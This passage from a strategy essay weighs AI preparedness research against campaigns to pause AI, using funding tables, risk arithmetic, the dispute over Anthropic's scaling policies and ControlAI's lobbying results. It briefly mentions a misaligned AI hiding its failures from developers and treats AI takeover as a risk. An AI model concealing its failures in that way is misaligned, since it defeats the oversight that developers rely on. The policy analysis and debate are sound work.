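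Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, reasons similarly about alignment. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, report that he considers three months hopelessly short for this work, partly because a misaligned AI could hide its failures and developers might have to stop and start over several times. He doubts that human researchers alone could finish in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at a hundred times human speed could finish in a few years. On his view, a short pause would not be enough even with expert AI help, but several decades might be unnecessary.

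### The cost of waiting

MacAskill's and Wei Dai's curves include only the benefits of time. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) also counts the harm of delay to people alive now, many of whom will die of illnesses that superintelligence might cure. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. He finds that, from these people's point of view, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many versions of his model, the best course is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully.

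Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* explains that Bostrom expects safety to improve fastest just after AGI is built, when researchers can study the actual system. The gains then shrink, so the best pause lasts perhaps weeks to months. A long delay is justified only if safety progresses at a moderate rate, because fast progress makes a long delay unnecessary and very slow progress means waiting achieves little. This is a problem for Wei Dai, since people alive today have little reason to wait for a solution that takes many decades.

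But this conclusion depends on leaving out future generations. Bostrom had planned to analyse which timing would minimise the risk to humanity's whole future, but dropped this to limit the paper's length. He warns that the paper doesn't settle which timeline is best overall. MacAskill and Wei Dai are mostly concerned with that longer future. A decade's delay takes up very little of it, so even a small reduction in risk could justify the wait.

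### Two hurdles and mixed strategies

The philosopher Toby Ord supplied the arithmetic about takeover and wasted potential in the comments on MacAskill's essay. In his example, humanity has a 90% chance of failing at each of these two hurdles, and halving both risks helps more than eliminating one. In MacAskill's variant, where wasted potential would mean losing only half of the future's value, eliminating the risk of takeover helps more than halving both risks.

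But eliminating one danger probably takes more work than halving two, so the comparison is fairer if both strategies take the same effort. Suppose we have two units of effort, and each unit halves one danger. Using both on takeover cuts that risk from 90% to 22.5%.

| | Both units on takeover | One unit on each danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's example | 7.75% | 30.25% |
| MacAskill's variant | 38.75% | 41.25% |

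Splitting the effort gives the better result in both examples, though only narrowly in MacAskill's. If two units of effort were enough to eliminate the risk of takeover, splitting would give the worse result in MacAskill's example but still the better one in Ord's.

The order also matters in MacAskill's variant. The first unit raises expected value from 5% to 27.5% if it goes to preventing takeover, but only to 7.5% if it goes to the other problems. The case for sending the next person to those problems therefore depends on how much work against takeover others are already doing. MacAskill thinks there is a lot, which is why he encourages people to work in more neglected areas. The movement can have a mixed strategy without each person splitting their time.

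Mixing matters less when the risks are small. If each hurdle had only a 10% chance of stopping humanity, removing one would raise the overall chance of success from 81% to 90%, and halving both would raise it to 90.25%. The philosopher Adam Elga similarly notes that one risk has a modest effect on the value of reducing another when the chance of surviving each is above 90%.

A pause could lower both dangers in Ord's example at once, so the example doesn't favour preparedness over a pause. Halving both would raise the chance of success from 1% to 30.25% without any other work. Preparedness advocates therefore have reason to want a pause, and to worry if their own work makes one less likely.

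### How much could preparation harm the chances of a pause?

A small extension of the arithmetic can include that worry. The model below is only an illustration with invented numbers, and neither side has proposed it. Let S0 be the chance of a good future without a pause, S1 the chance with one, and q the probability of a pause without a particular programme of preparation. The programme adds a to S0 and b to S1, but lowers the probability of a pause by c.

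Without the programme, the overall chance of success is (1 − q)S0 + qS1. With it, the chance is (1 − q + c)(S0 + a) + (q − c)(S1 + b). Subtracting one from the other shows that preparation pays if

(1 − q)a + qb > c[(S1 + b) − (S0 + a)].

The left side is the average benefit of preparation. The right side is the reduction in the chance of a pause, multiplied by how much a pause would improve the outcome.

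Suppose S0 = 0.3, S1 = 0.6 and q = 0.1. Preparation adds one percentage point without a pause (a = 0.01) and three with one (b = 0.03), since people would have longer to use it. The average benefit of preparation is then 1.2 percentage points, and a pause adds 32, so preparation helps overall unless it lowers the chance of a pause by more than 3.75 percentage points, from 10% to below 6.25%.

The next table varies q and a and holds the other inputs fixed. The range for q comes from AI 2040, which, according to Rodriguez and Cox, gives its plan or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. The plan is a slowdown that includes a pause in the mid-2030s, so this estimate is only a rough guide to the chance of a pause. Each entry is the largest fall in the chance of a pause, in percentage points, at which preparation still breaks even.

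| Benefit of preparation without a pause (a) | q = 5% | q = 10% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 1 point | 3.4 | 3.75 | 4.4 |
| 2 points | Any fall | 6.8 | 7.1 |

The result depends much more on a than on q. Colbourn thinks preparation is useful almost only in futures where somebody has first stopped AI, which puts a near zero. At q = 10%, he should then oppose a programme that lowers the chance of a pause by even one point. Someone who puts a at two points and q at 5% should support the programme even if it reduces the chance of a pause to zero. The two could agree completely about how preparation affects the politics and still disagree about whether to prepare.

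Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* suggests one reason why a might be small. A 30% chance of a good future could mean that the outcome is open and effort can shift it, or that the future is either almost certain to be good or nearly doomed, and we don't know which. In the second case, preparation would have much less influence, even though the probability is the same. A pause might also have less influence, which would narrow the gap between S0 and S1.

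Someone who expects more from a pause should tolerate less harm to its chances. Kokotajlo puts the risk of catastrophe at about 15% even with his plan, and thinks loss of control is more likely than not under present conditions. If S1 is therefore set at 0.85 and S0 at 0.4, the original break-even point falls from 3.75 to about 2.6 points. Both values of S are probably too high, since avoiding catastrophe doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

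The loss c has to include both the reduction in support for a pause that preparation causes and the support that the same people would have won by campaigning instead. It could also be negative, if preparation made a pause easier to achieve, and then any programme with positive a and b would be worthwhile.

The allowance also shrinks with the size of the programme. If a fellowship brings one hundredth of the benefits in the original example, it breaks even at a loss of about 0.04 percentage points, or one chance in 2,500. We could not detect an effect that small in any survey or election, so we have to judge a single fellowship using evidence about larger shifts of people, money and political support.

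## Does preparedness take money and people from efforts to stop AI?

A donation to Forethought sets back the campaigns to stop AI only if the donor was able and willing to fund either kind of work, would otherwise have given to a campaign rather than, say, technical safety research, and the campaign had a good use for the money. The same goes for people deciding where to work. Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, clearly thinks many of them could switch. Fournes's *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* urged everyone working in AI safety to drop their work for a few days and contact politicians and journalists.

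Each condition reduces the possible loss. Suppose 80% of Forethought's money comes from donors who could fund either side, 20% of that money would otherwise have gone to campaigns, and the campaigns could have used 90% of that share well. With these invented figures, the campaigns lose about 14 cents for every dollar Forethought receives. If the share were 5% instead of 20%, they would lose less than 4 cents.

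### Budgets and staff

MIRI (2025) and Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* give planned budgets for 2026. The ControlAI figure is a rough inference from Fournes's estimate that its budget is about ten times PauseAI's.

| Group | Money | Staff | Known funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | Under $600,000 in total, 2023 to mid-2026 | Small paid team, 2026 | Grants and donations |
| PauseAI US | $200,000 grant, 2026 | Small team | Future of Life Institute, individual donors |
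| ControlAI | Probably low millions of dollars a year, 2026 | Fewer than 15, 2025 | Donations |
| MIRI | $7.1 million spent in 2025, about $8 million planned for 2026 | About 7 in communications plus a governance team, 2025 | Dustin Moskovitz, Survival and Flourishing Fund, about 350 smaller donors |
| Forethought | $4.1 million or $5.1 million planned for 2026 | 13 or 16 full-time posts, 2026 | Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving recommend it to donors |

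MIRI, the largest group that wants to stop AI, has about twice Forethought's budget. PauseAI Global has averaged less than $200,000 a year, about a twentieth of Forethought's budget. These differences don't show that one group took money from another, since PauseAI Global might have just as little money if Forethought had never existed.

In June 2026, PauseAI Global's leaders announced that its money would run out in October. It needed $300,000 a year to survive, about $1 million to grow as planned, and about $3.5 million to run paid campaigns and hire many more organisers. Fournes later reported a donation that would keep it running for another two months. National groups depended on the same money. Joseph Miller estimated that PauseAI UK cost about £100,000 a year. PauseAI Global had paid all of this but could continue only until mid-2026. PauseAI also tried to raise €21,000 to give ten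 volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026.

PauseAI US is a separate legal entity. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a $200,000 grant for raising public awareness. PauseAI US has a small team, which has founded more than 50 local groups in 25 states and held 194 meetings with lawmakers.

MIRI's finances moved the other way. In December 2025 it set out to raise $6 million in its first fundraiser since 2019. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Moskovitz gave $10 million, and MIRI's reserves roughly tripled overall. Forethought, meanwhile, had enough for its smaller budget only until mid-December 2026 and was asking for another $3.9 million. So in 2026 the preparedness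 group was looking for money while the main advocate of a halt had plenty.

### Which funders could support either side

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts its public AI safety grants at about $400 million in 2025 and projects $1 billion for 2026. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving endorsed Forethought, and Moskovitz's own gift to MIRI would pay for more than two years of Forethought's smaller budget. At least one very large donor has therefore been able to support both sides.

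The clearest supporter of restrictions is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. His priorities include speed limits for AI, committees that could veto projects, and off switches. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* gives a total of $34.33 million for that year's round, though far from all of it was for restricting AI.

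The *AI safety funder bulletin* describes eleven funders, and only Tallinn's fund lists restricting AI among its priorities. The descriptions are short, so the others may also support such work. But some of their stated priorities are close to Forethought's. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, concentrates on misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between advanced AI systems. Longview, which mainly advises wealthy donors, runs a fund for digital minds. The OpenAI Foundation supports work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. It also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it is unlikely to back a halt.

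The same bulletin forecasts that Macroscopic's AI safety giving will rise from $30 million in 2025 to $100 million in 2026, and Longview's from $60 million to $350 million. It forecasts about $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, slightly less than before. These are rough estimates, and some of the money is counted twice. Still, when total funding grows this fast, a grant to a preparedness group is less likely to reduce another group's funding. But most of the growth is at funders that have not listed restricting AI as a priority, so campaigns for restrictions may get little of it.

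Legal rules also separate the two pools. Elmore wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that many common charitable funding sources exclude her group because it is political. ControlAI's American arm is a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit that can lobby much more freely than a charity, but its donors get no tax deduction. Donors to Forethought can get a deduction in the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. Donations were ControlAI's main source of income from February to December 2025, according to its 2026 filing in the German Bundestag's lobby register. ControlAI asks individuals to get in touch if they can give $100,000 or more and is not set up to take smaller gifts, so most of Forethought's smaller donors could not switch to it.

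Donors who don't mind losing the tax deduction can also pay for election campaigns. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported in October that political action committees favouring AI safety had become major funders in the American midterms. They had grown while Leading the Future, an industry-backed committee that started with more than $100 million, reported no new donations for the quarter. The pro-safety committees probably compete with ControlAI for donors more directly than a research organisation does.

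### Where the money would otherwise have gone

All five groups together spend less than $20 million a year, about a twentieth of what Coefficient Giving gave to AI safety in 2025. Most AI safety money goes elsewhere. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments made in 2025 to one safety research organisation, with Coefficient Giving among the main supporters. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, lists a $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 in its *Funders*. That grant would cover Forethought's smaller budget for five and a half years. Donors who stopped funding Forethought would have many other places to give before turning to a protest movement.

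Campaigners can reasonably answer that this makes their position worse. If technical research, measurement and preparedness all take priority over efforts to stop AI, each takes a little money and some people from those efforts. Still, judging by budgets alone, preparedness would be a small part of that problem.

Some of PauseAI's trouble in raising money has nothing to do with preparedness. In an older forum discussion, one person argued that many people in AI safety oppose a pause by only the relatively responsible companies, which they thought PauseAI wanted. They also thought that any organisation that really tried to pause AI would alienate many people who like the general idea. Another participant suggested having ten or more organisations with somewhat different versions of the goal. PauseAI Global's leaders now insist that they want a binding treaty and never a unilateral pause, but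 their 2026 appeal was criticised for including too little information about PauseAI US. A funder with doubts like these would probably have turned PauseAI down even if there were no preparedness work to fund.

### Why people choose research over campaigning

MacAskill has said that public campaigning brings less pay and more hostility than technical work. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour write in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that many ControlAI staff could earn much more in the private sector. Even with $50 million a year, they would expect to offer public awareness staff roughly $100,000 to $200,000, while Anthropic advertised a marketing job at $255,000 to $320,000. Fournes worked full-time for PauseAI for two years without pay.

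AI companies and technical research groups therefore probably take more potential campaigners than Forethought does. But preparedness work could still draw people away from campaigning if they have already decided against a technical job. Forethought's smaller budget is about $317,000 per full-time post, including programmes and overheads. Someone who is worried about AI but needs a steady income will probably choose the research post over a job at a campaign that may close within months.

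Preparedness work has almost certainly not taken the best-known people at Forethought away from campaigning to stop AI, because they would not have joined a campaign anyway. Moorhouse had doubts about whether a pause was feasible. MacAskill went further in his 2025 reply to Bensinger, writing that he changed his mind often but leaned towards thinking that faster AI development at that moment was mildly good, partly because society would start paying attention to AI earlier.

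Tax Geek, the inequality researcher who wanted a pause but saw no way to help bring one about, is a better candidate. The researcher, who commented on *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, meets two of the conditions for a drain by having relevant skills and preferring a pause, but lacked a job to do. Campaign groups could provide one, for example by asking such people to brief legislators on how AI might concentrate wealth. These groups would have many more people to ask if the effective altruism movement reached MacAskill's target of about 15% of its people working mainly on the newer causes.

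In the same discussion, calebp, who mostly disagreed with Dickens, agreed that the community has many researchers and too few people doing other things, but suspected that many of those other things would not help much with the transition problems. Both remarks are opinions, but they suggest that people used to writing papers may keep doing so out of habit, with or without Forethought.

### Could campaigns use more money and people?

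PauseAI Global needs more money. About two hundred people apply to volunteer each month, faster than the central organisation can take them in, though some national groups have room. A Forethought researcher who resigned to volunteer might have to wait for a place, whereas the cost of that researcher's post for a year would cover the budget PauseAI Global needs to survive. Fournes is more than 80% confident that ten times the resources would let PauseAI build a large, well-directed movement within two years. He was raising money, and the forecast is optimistic, but it is hard to dispute that $300,000 makes more difference to an organisation about to close than to one with two years of reserves.

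The shortage extends beyond PauseAI. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) writes that grassroots groups are very underfunded compared with the rest of AI safety, and wants money to reach them within weeks. Gates founded one such group and so knows the field from the inside, but may also overrate it.

ControlAI provides more evidence that a single hire can matter. According to Miotti and colleagues, one employee in Canada with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year, and several parliamentary hearings followed. They regard success with junior staff as proof that the method can be expanded. That success also means ControlAI doesn't depend on the few people who could do Forethought's research, so losing one of them to Forethought would hurt it less. MIRI is more exposed because in 2025 it was looking for governance researchers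 and people who could write clearly on technical subjects, and Forethought might want the same people. After the donations it received in early 2026, though, MIRI needed extra money less than the others did.

Miotti and colleagues think $50 million a year would give them about a 10% chance of securing an international ban, though they call this mostly gut feeling. If the chance rose in proportion to the money, each million dollars would add 0.2 percentage points. Losing 14% of Forethought's $4.1 million would then lower the chance by about 0.12 points.

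In the earlier example, where a good future has a 30% chance without a pause and a 60% chance with one, a year of Forethought's work would make up for this loss if it raised those chances by about 0.03 and 0.09 percentage points. These are small increases, but nobody knows whether Forethought's work achieves them. The estimate of the loss is probably too high in one respect, because ControlAI expects to need its $50 million every year for several years. It could be too low if a small sum determines whether a group survives.

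### A donor put off by talk of stopping

Calls to stop AI can also drive away money for AI safety. In the reply to Bensinger, MacAskill described a 2024 conversation with someone who took AI takeover very seriously and could have doubled all philanthropic spending on AI safety. MacAskill tried to persuade this person to start giving, but the conversation was "a total misfire" because the potential donor took AI safety to mean stopping AI development, thought that would never happen, and was annoyed to keep hearing the idea. MacAskill guessed that a large part of the reason was Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME*, which called for a worldwide shutdown.

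A stop advocate replied that anyone who considered stopping AI a dumb idea could hardly be taking the risk of takeover seriously. The advocate argued that people have to try for a pause whether or not it looks realistic, and that the easier measures MacAskill preferred would not bring the risk of takeover below 50%. The advocate did not dispute that AI safety lost the money, but denied that spending it on those measures would have bought much safety.

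If MacAskill read the situation correctly, this one misunderstanding cost more than every group in the table spends in a year. But the story is about one unnamed person, and the explanation is MacAskill's guess. A donor annoyed by campaigners might have found another reason to keep the money. The story also gives some support to the complaint about inevitability, because the donor dismissed stopping AI as something that would never happen. A donor who thought a pause was possible might have given money in response to the same appeal.

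MacAskill had a broader worry than the distraction he had complained of in his review. He feared that promoting a decades-long ban would lead people to give up on AI risk because they thought the ban hopeless. This worry mirrors the objection to his own agenda. But campaigns may also attract new donors. Of the roughly 350 people who gave to MIRI in its December fundraiser, 195 had not given to it before. They gave about $680,000, which was 38% of the donations and more than PauseAI Global had spent in its whole existence, though some of them may have moved their money from other AI safety groups.

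### Data that would settle the question

Forethought could ask its donors where they would have given their money if it had not been fundraising. People are bad at answering hypothetical questions, so researchers should also look at what donors do. When an organisation fills its funding gap and turns away further gifts, researchers can see where those donors give instead. MIRI's donors could be asked the same questions to find out whether campaigns to stop AI take money from preparedness.

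To find out whether preparedness draws people away from efforts to stop AI, researchers would learn most by following applicants who narrowly missed a job at a preparedness group. Forethought, for example, advertised research posts in October 2025 and expected to hire at least three people. Those it almost hired probably resemble those it did hire, so their jobs a year later would show roughly what the successful applicants would have done otherwise. One hiring round is too small to settle this, so researchers would have to combine many rounds and fellowships across preparedness groups. They could also ask people who turned down jobs at ControlAI or MIRI where they went and why.

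PauseAI Global worries that it might absorb money that would do more good elsewhere. It admits that this is hard to observe, but one sign it watches for is whether its donations come from the same pool as funding for other valuable work. Preparedness groups could publish the same information. If a fifth of their donors' money and a fifth of the applicants they narrowly rejected went to campaigns, the estimate of 14 cents lost per dollar would be about right. If almost none did, campaigners would do better to look for money and recruits in technical safety research, which has much more of both.

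## Does preparing weaken political support for stopping?

Preparation could weaken support for a halt even if it takes no money or staff from the campaigns for one. Wei Dai fears that people who build careers on the problems of the AGI transition will become too sure of their solutions and argue against a pause when society needs one. Many advocates of stopping fear that companies and governments will accept a milder measure instead.

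### Experts with a stake in their own answers

Wei Dai's worry is based on people's common tendency to be overconfident about their own ideas. If somebody proposes a long pause because the transition problems remain unsolved, legislators will consult the people who have spent years on those problems. Their income, status and sense of identity depend on having good solutions, and they may say that the work is nearly done.

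Wei Dai thinks he learned to doubt himself in cryptography, where people often found clear flaws in ideas he had thought secure. He doubts that others can easily get the same training. Nobody can break a theory of consciousness the way a cryptographer breaks a cipher, so someone can build a career on a wrong theory for decades.

He wanted the movement to say early on that the transition problems might not be solvable in time without a long pause, but he did not ask people to stop working on them. In his reply, MacAskill discussed the value of extra time but did not address the worry about the movement.

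Researchers can also have an incentive not to declare a problem solved, since a researcher with a grant to study it benefits if it stays unsolved. Philosophers of mind, for example, rarely claim to have finished their work. People who have to certify something are under more pressure to declare success, for example when their employer wants to release a model. Wei Dai's mechanism is therefore probably a greater danger inside AI companies than at a research organisation like Forethought.

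### When a milder measure replaces a halt

A hypothetical vote shows when a milder measure does harm. Suppose 100 legislators can choose a halt, compulsory safety plans, or no action. Forty prefer a halt, then safety plans, then no action. Thirty-five prefer no action, then safety plans, then a halt. The remaining 25 prefer safety plans, and the outcome depends on their second choice.

| Second choice of the 25 | If safety plans are not on offer | If safety plans are on offer |
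|---|---|---|
| A halt | The halt beats nothing, 65 to 35 | Safety plans beat the halt, 60 to 40 |
| Nothing | The halt loses to nothing, 40 to 60 | Safety plans beat nothing, 65 to 35 |

If the 25 would settle for a halt, offering them safety plans instead loses the campaigners a halt they could have won. If the 25 would rather have no law than a halt, the offer adds some safety without preventing a halt. The second case probably fits 2026 better, since a halt is still a long way off. But a milder law could affect later votes, because it might persuade the 25 that the danger is under control or give them the inspectors they would want before trusting a halt.

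### The 2023 dispute over responsible scaling policies

People in AI safety had this argument in 2023 about responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable. Holden Karnofsky, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, developed the idea with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy said it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind.

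Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who both later worked with ControlAI, attacked the policies that year. They had been asking politicians, investors and others to support a stop. They reported that people had told them many times that this was a minority view and that most of the AI safety community saw an acceptable way to keep building larger models. They complained that Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

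Leahy and Alfour believed that many supporters of the policies privately thought all progress towards AGI should stop, but kept quiet to seem reasonable and keep their influence. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, and argued that it made honesty harder for everyone else. They wrote that people who complain about the limits of respectable opinion are themselves setting those limits.

Several readers rejected the accusation. One pointed out that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass. Another asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy and the companies held the view that Leahy and Alfour attributed to them. If they didn't, the accusation would misrepresent ordinary disagreement as secret dishonesty.

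A more sympathetic reader recalled a May 2023 Senate hearing at which Senator Blumenthal asked Sam Altman about his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman answered by talking about jobs. The scientist Gary Marcus, another witness, told the senators that Altman had not revealed his worst fear. Altman then said he feared causing "significant harm to the world". The episode makes the suspicion understandable, but Altman was running an AI company, and his evasiveness is weak evidence about the people who designed the scaling policies.

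Karnofsky said publicly what Leahy and Alfour wanted such people to say. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if companies built it soon and in roughly the current way. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation and possibly lasting decades, on larger models, the most useful hardware and important improvements in algorithms.

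He nevertheless preferred to promote scaling policies, because he thought a campaign for a pause might produce only a partial one. Governments might ban large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, and progress would be extremely fast once the ban ended. Or the most careful developers might stop while others continued.

Karnofsky also wanted a wider coalition. He thought people could agree to stop if a model proved dangerous, even if they thought the dangers were far off, expected researchers to solve them in time, or cared more about staying ahead of rival countries. A participant in a related debate argued that a conditional pause should also meet less opposition because it doesn't require anyone to give up something they are already doing.

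Karnofsky thought the most valuable step was to get people to agree that they had to prepare for a pause at all, because they could tighten the conditions later. He acknowledged that governments might treat the companies' promises as sufficient. To reduce that risk, he wanted supporters to say openly that the promises were not enough. He did not want to be "even a small obstacle to big things happening".

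Karnofsky predicted that conditional promises would lead towards stricter regulation, while Leahy and Alfour predicted that companies would use them as an excuse to continue.

### What happened to the promises

In February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped an earlier commitment to pause if the company could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update so far. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust, since Anthropic gave up a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

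Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025, argued for the change. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He had wanted the policies to make companies work harder on safeguards, give regulators something tested to copy, and build agreement about the risks. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons, work that required many departments to cooperate.

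Karnofsky's description of the old policy's problems also provides some of the best evidence for Wei Dai's mechanism. Anthropic's leaders thought its models might well reach the next danger thresholds within two years. The policy seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers once they did, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that so soon without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down about as much. He writes that staff writing risk reports under the old rules would constantly have had to argue either that a model was below the threshold or that its safeguards were good enough.

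Karnofsky concluded that Anthropic should remove the penalty so that its staff could report the risks honestly. A stop advocate would more likely conclude that someone outside the company should assess the risks. Either remedy could reduce the pressure, but only the second would leave it possible for a bad result to stop anything.

The evidence was also less clear than the designers had hoped. In May 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards because it could no longer show convincingly that a particular risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single threshold that would come early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough for campaigners to win global action.

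Readers of his post reopened the 2023 dispute. One estimated that about 60% of the AI safety community's talent and funding had gone into tests for dangerous abilities and promises tied to them. This reader thought the community should have asked governments directly to slow AI down, since conditional rules had proved even less popular than direct ones. Someone on the other side of the dispute conceded that the critic's view of the policies had "aged better than mine".

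Karnofsky drew the opposite lesson. He had seen almost no political will to limit the size of training runs, so he thought events had strengthened the case against campaigning for an immediate pause. The critic replied that political will was about what they had expected in 2023, or slightly higher. Nobody can check what would have happened if the 60% had campaigned for limits instead.

There is better evidence that the promises reassured people. The same critic said Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, often when the critic accused it of pushing AI capabilities forward. Another reader said people had made career decisions because of the commitment to pause. Karnofsky accepted that such claims were probably partly true, but was surprised at how few specific examples he had seen.

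Companies' scaling policies did influence regulation. Karnofsky says that much of the most promising legislation requires companies to have something like a scaling policy, but that no law has come close to requiring a pause under stated conditions. A reader objected that under the EU's code of practice, companies are already supposed to proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable. But the companies make that determination themselves, using much the same methods as in their scaling policies, so the rule restricts them less than it appears to.

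Anthropic has since moved partly back towards restraint. In version 3.1, from April 2026, it made clear that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). In October it announced plans for a policy framework on the pace of AI development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

In November Anthropic went further and delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model, and that no security incident had caused the delay. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay if he is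 not satisfied with progress by January.

Nine months after dropping its commitment to delay training, Anthropic delayed training anyway. This counts against the idea that only a binding promise can make a company wait. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and he proposes laws to control its speed instead. Leahy and Alfour's 2023 complaint would also apply to this proposal. A legislator who doesn't want a halt can now cite a plan for slower progress from the head of a leading company.

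### ControlAI's results in Parliament

Alfour extended the complaint to most of the AI safety community in an essay from February 2026. He devised ControlAI's strategy of telling lawmakers directly about the risk of extinction and asking them to act, and he thinks the community keeps producing respectable alternatives to it. A worried investor can put money into Anthropic, an engineer can join a safety team or a testing organisation, and a policy specialist can join a think tank that hardly ever mentions extinction to politicians. He blames unease, self-interest and a taste for clever plans rather than a conspiracy, and says funders repeatedly asked him why he didn't do something less problematic.

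Alfour doesn't mention preparedness research, but it would fit easily on his list. His evidence against the cautious approach is ControlAI's experience with British lawmakers. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed more than 150 of them and 112 backed its campaign, although experts had warned it that politicians would not be receptive to talk of superintelligence and extinction. The House of Lords held two debates on the subject in January 2026.

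A critic in the comments counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112. The rest sat in the Lords or in the Welsh, Scottish and Northern Irish assemblies. The critic looked up five of the 35 and found that one had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing on AI or something about deepfakes, sexualised images or data centres. The critic did not find 35 signatures for a statement critical of AI remarkable, since 33 MPs had signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots at about the same time.

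Alfour answered that he had wanted to show that people were wrong to think the subject was off limits, not to report on ControlAI's impact. The signatures support that claim, but as the critic pointed out, they don't show that his approach works better than testing models or strengthening government safety institutes. Another commenter said that passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money would require much deeper conviction than signing a vague statement.

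In May 2026 lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, and a co-author tried to measure the results. They belong to a group that works with ControlAI and that some of its staff founded, and they disclose this. By 5 May ControlAI had 125 signatories from more than 160 meetings, with about three staff members doing the work. Nearly half of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The co-authors compared this with eight other British campaigns. Three are close enough for a rough comparison of speed:

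| Campaign | Signatures | Time | Signatures per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 members of all UK legislatures | 16 months | 7.8 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 MPs and peers | About 5.5 years | 3.7 |
| People's Pledge (referendum on the EU) | 87 MPs | About 12 months | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 signatures on a motion | 3.5 years | 9.8 |

ControlAI did well for a tiny team with no contacts, working on an unfamiliar subject. But the People's Pledge counted only MPs, and ControlAI signed up about 46 of them, or roughly three a month. The Big Ask asked for less, since signing a parliamentary motion commits an MP to very little, but it ended with a binding climate law, and ControlAI has achieved nothing comparable yet.

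The British signatories also did not ask for a ban. Their statement says that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and it calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. In July, Ahmed (2026) interviewed Luciana Berger, the member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign, for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* Berger defined success as official recognition of the threat, guardrails, and serious investment in Britain's own AI, the last of which would please some AI developers.

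*What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2026) explains that ControlAI deliberately began by raising awareness and moved on to the case for prohibition as lawmakers came to understand the issue. If a milder request always made a harder one less likely to succeed, ControlAI would have been undermining its own campaign. Its supporters have also helped to produce a practical proposal, an amendment backed by eleven MPs that would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. This power would be part of an off switch.

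ControlAI has since made the harder request directly, calling for an international agreement to prohibit superintelligence. More than 30 Canadian MPs and senators supported the call, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. Andrea Miotti (2026) reported in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the organisation had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026, though the number of briefings doesn't show whether they persuaded anyone.

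ControlAI doesn't object to preparation itself. Miotti, its chief executive, expects radical disruption even with a global ban, because powerful AI would still exist. He says the next job would be to build institutions that let humanity thrive alongside it. He and Forethought disagree mainly about what should come first.

### Holly Elmore on working inside and outside the system

Holly Elmore, who founded PauseAI US, thinks that moderate and radical campaigners can help each other. In 2023 she described an "inside game" of working within a system to change it, for instance by advising officials or joining a company, and an "outside game" of putting pressure on it with protests and public campaigns.

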